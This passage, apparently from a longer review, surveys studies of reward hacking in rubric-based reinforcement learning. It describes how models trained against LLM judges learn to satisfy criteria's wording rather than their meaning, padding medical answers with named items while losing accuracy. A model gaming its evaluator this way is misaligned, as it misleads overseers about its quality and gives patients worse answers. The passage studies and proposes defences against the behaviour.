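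A simple check could have revealed the problem before training. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases, edited them and recalculated the reward. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as rewording an answer changed it. This is a better way to inspect a measure than reading it, because the formula for R looks harmless and every line of a rubric may be good advice.

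### Judges and omissions

A language model used as a judge can give credit when an answer meets only some of a criterion's requirements. A classical expert system avoids this error because its engine tests each condition mechanically, so a rule that requires two conditions can't fire when only one holds. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which a judge gave credit that three stronger models all refused. In 36 per cent of them, the criterion required several things and the answer supplied only some. In most of the others, the judge inferred something the answer never stated, or accepted a related idea or just the right general topic in place of the specific claim.

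Training makes such errors more common, because the model learns which answers pass. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often the three stronger models disagreed when an answer was judged to pass a criterion it had not passed at the previous check. With a weak judge on medical questions, the rate of disagreement rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training, while with a better judge it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

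*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, the judge's biases, and random noise. Training raises this total. If a longer answer loses 0.05 in quality but gains 0.10 from a judge's bias toward length, the reward rises by 0.05. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses the term "linguistic reward hacking" for answers that satisfy the wording of a criterion but violate its meaning.

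Even a perfect judge could only apply the criteria it was given. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, even with the better judge, the three stronger models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of medical questions when using the rubric, but chose the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

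This is probably because it is easier to list what an answer should contain than everything that could be wrong with it. About 90 per cent of the weight in these rubrics was for including something, and less than 9 per cent was for being correct or leaving something out. Nearly all of MYCIN's screening rules, including the one about tetracycline, were of the second kind. Mahmoud and colleagues present this explanation as a correlation, and they trained each version only once.

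*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the loss to addition. When its researchers grouped the medical criteria without rewording them, they recovered a third of the lost appropriateness, while cutting the length of the answers by 42 per cent recovered almost none. This is good evidence that addition causes some of the loss, but two-thirds of it remains unexplained, so missing criteria may well matter too. ProRubric's own design assumes that some are missing. It restores a prohibition by adding a "failure clause" to each group, a sentence describing something that cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains, such as delaying urgent care.

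*RubricArmor* (2026) corrects defects in a rubric before training begins. It also describes a method called Rubric Dropout, which leaves out a random selection of criteria at every training step so that the rubric keeps changing. This makes it harder for the model to exploit one badly worded criterion, but it doesn't add criteria that are missing from the rubric.

All these results come from fairly small models, and other language models did most of the judging, so the exact figures may not carry over to the largest systems or to human readers. ProRubric did better than ordinary rubric training on both medical scores, with 35.0 on the detailed checklists and 36.8 on the doctors' criteria. The untrained model beat both methods on the doctors' criteria, with 54.1, and a version trained only to imitate example answers, without any reward, scored even higher. However, the untrained model's cautious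 answers left out much of what the checklists required.
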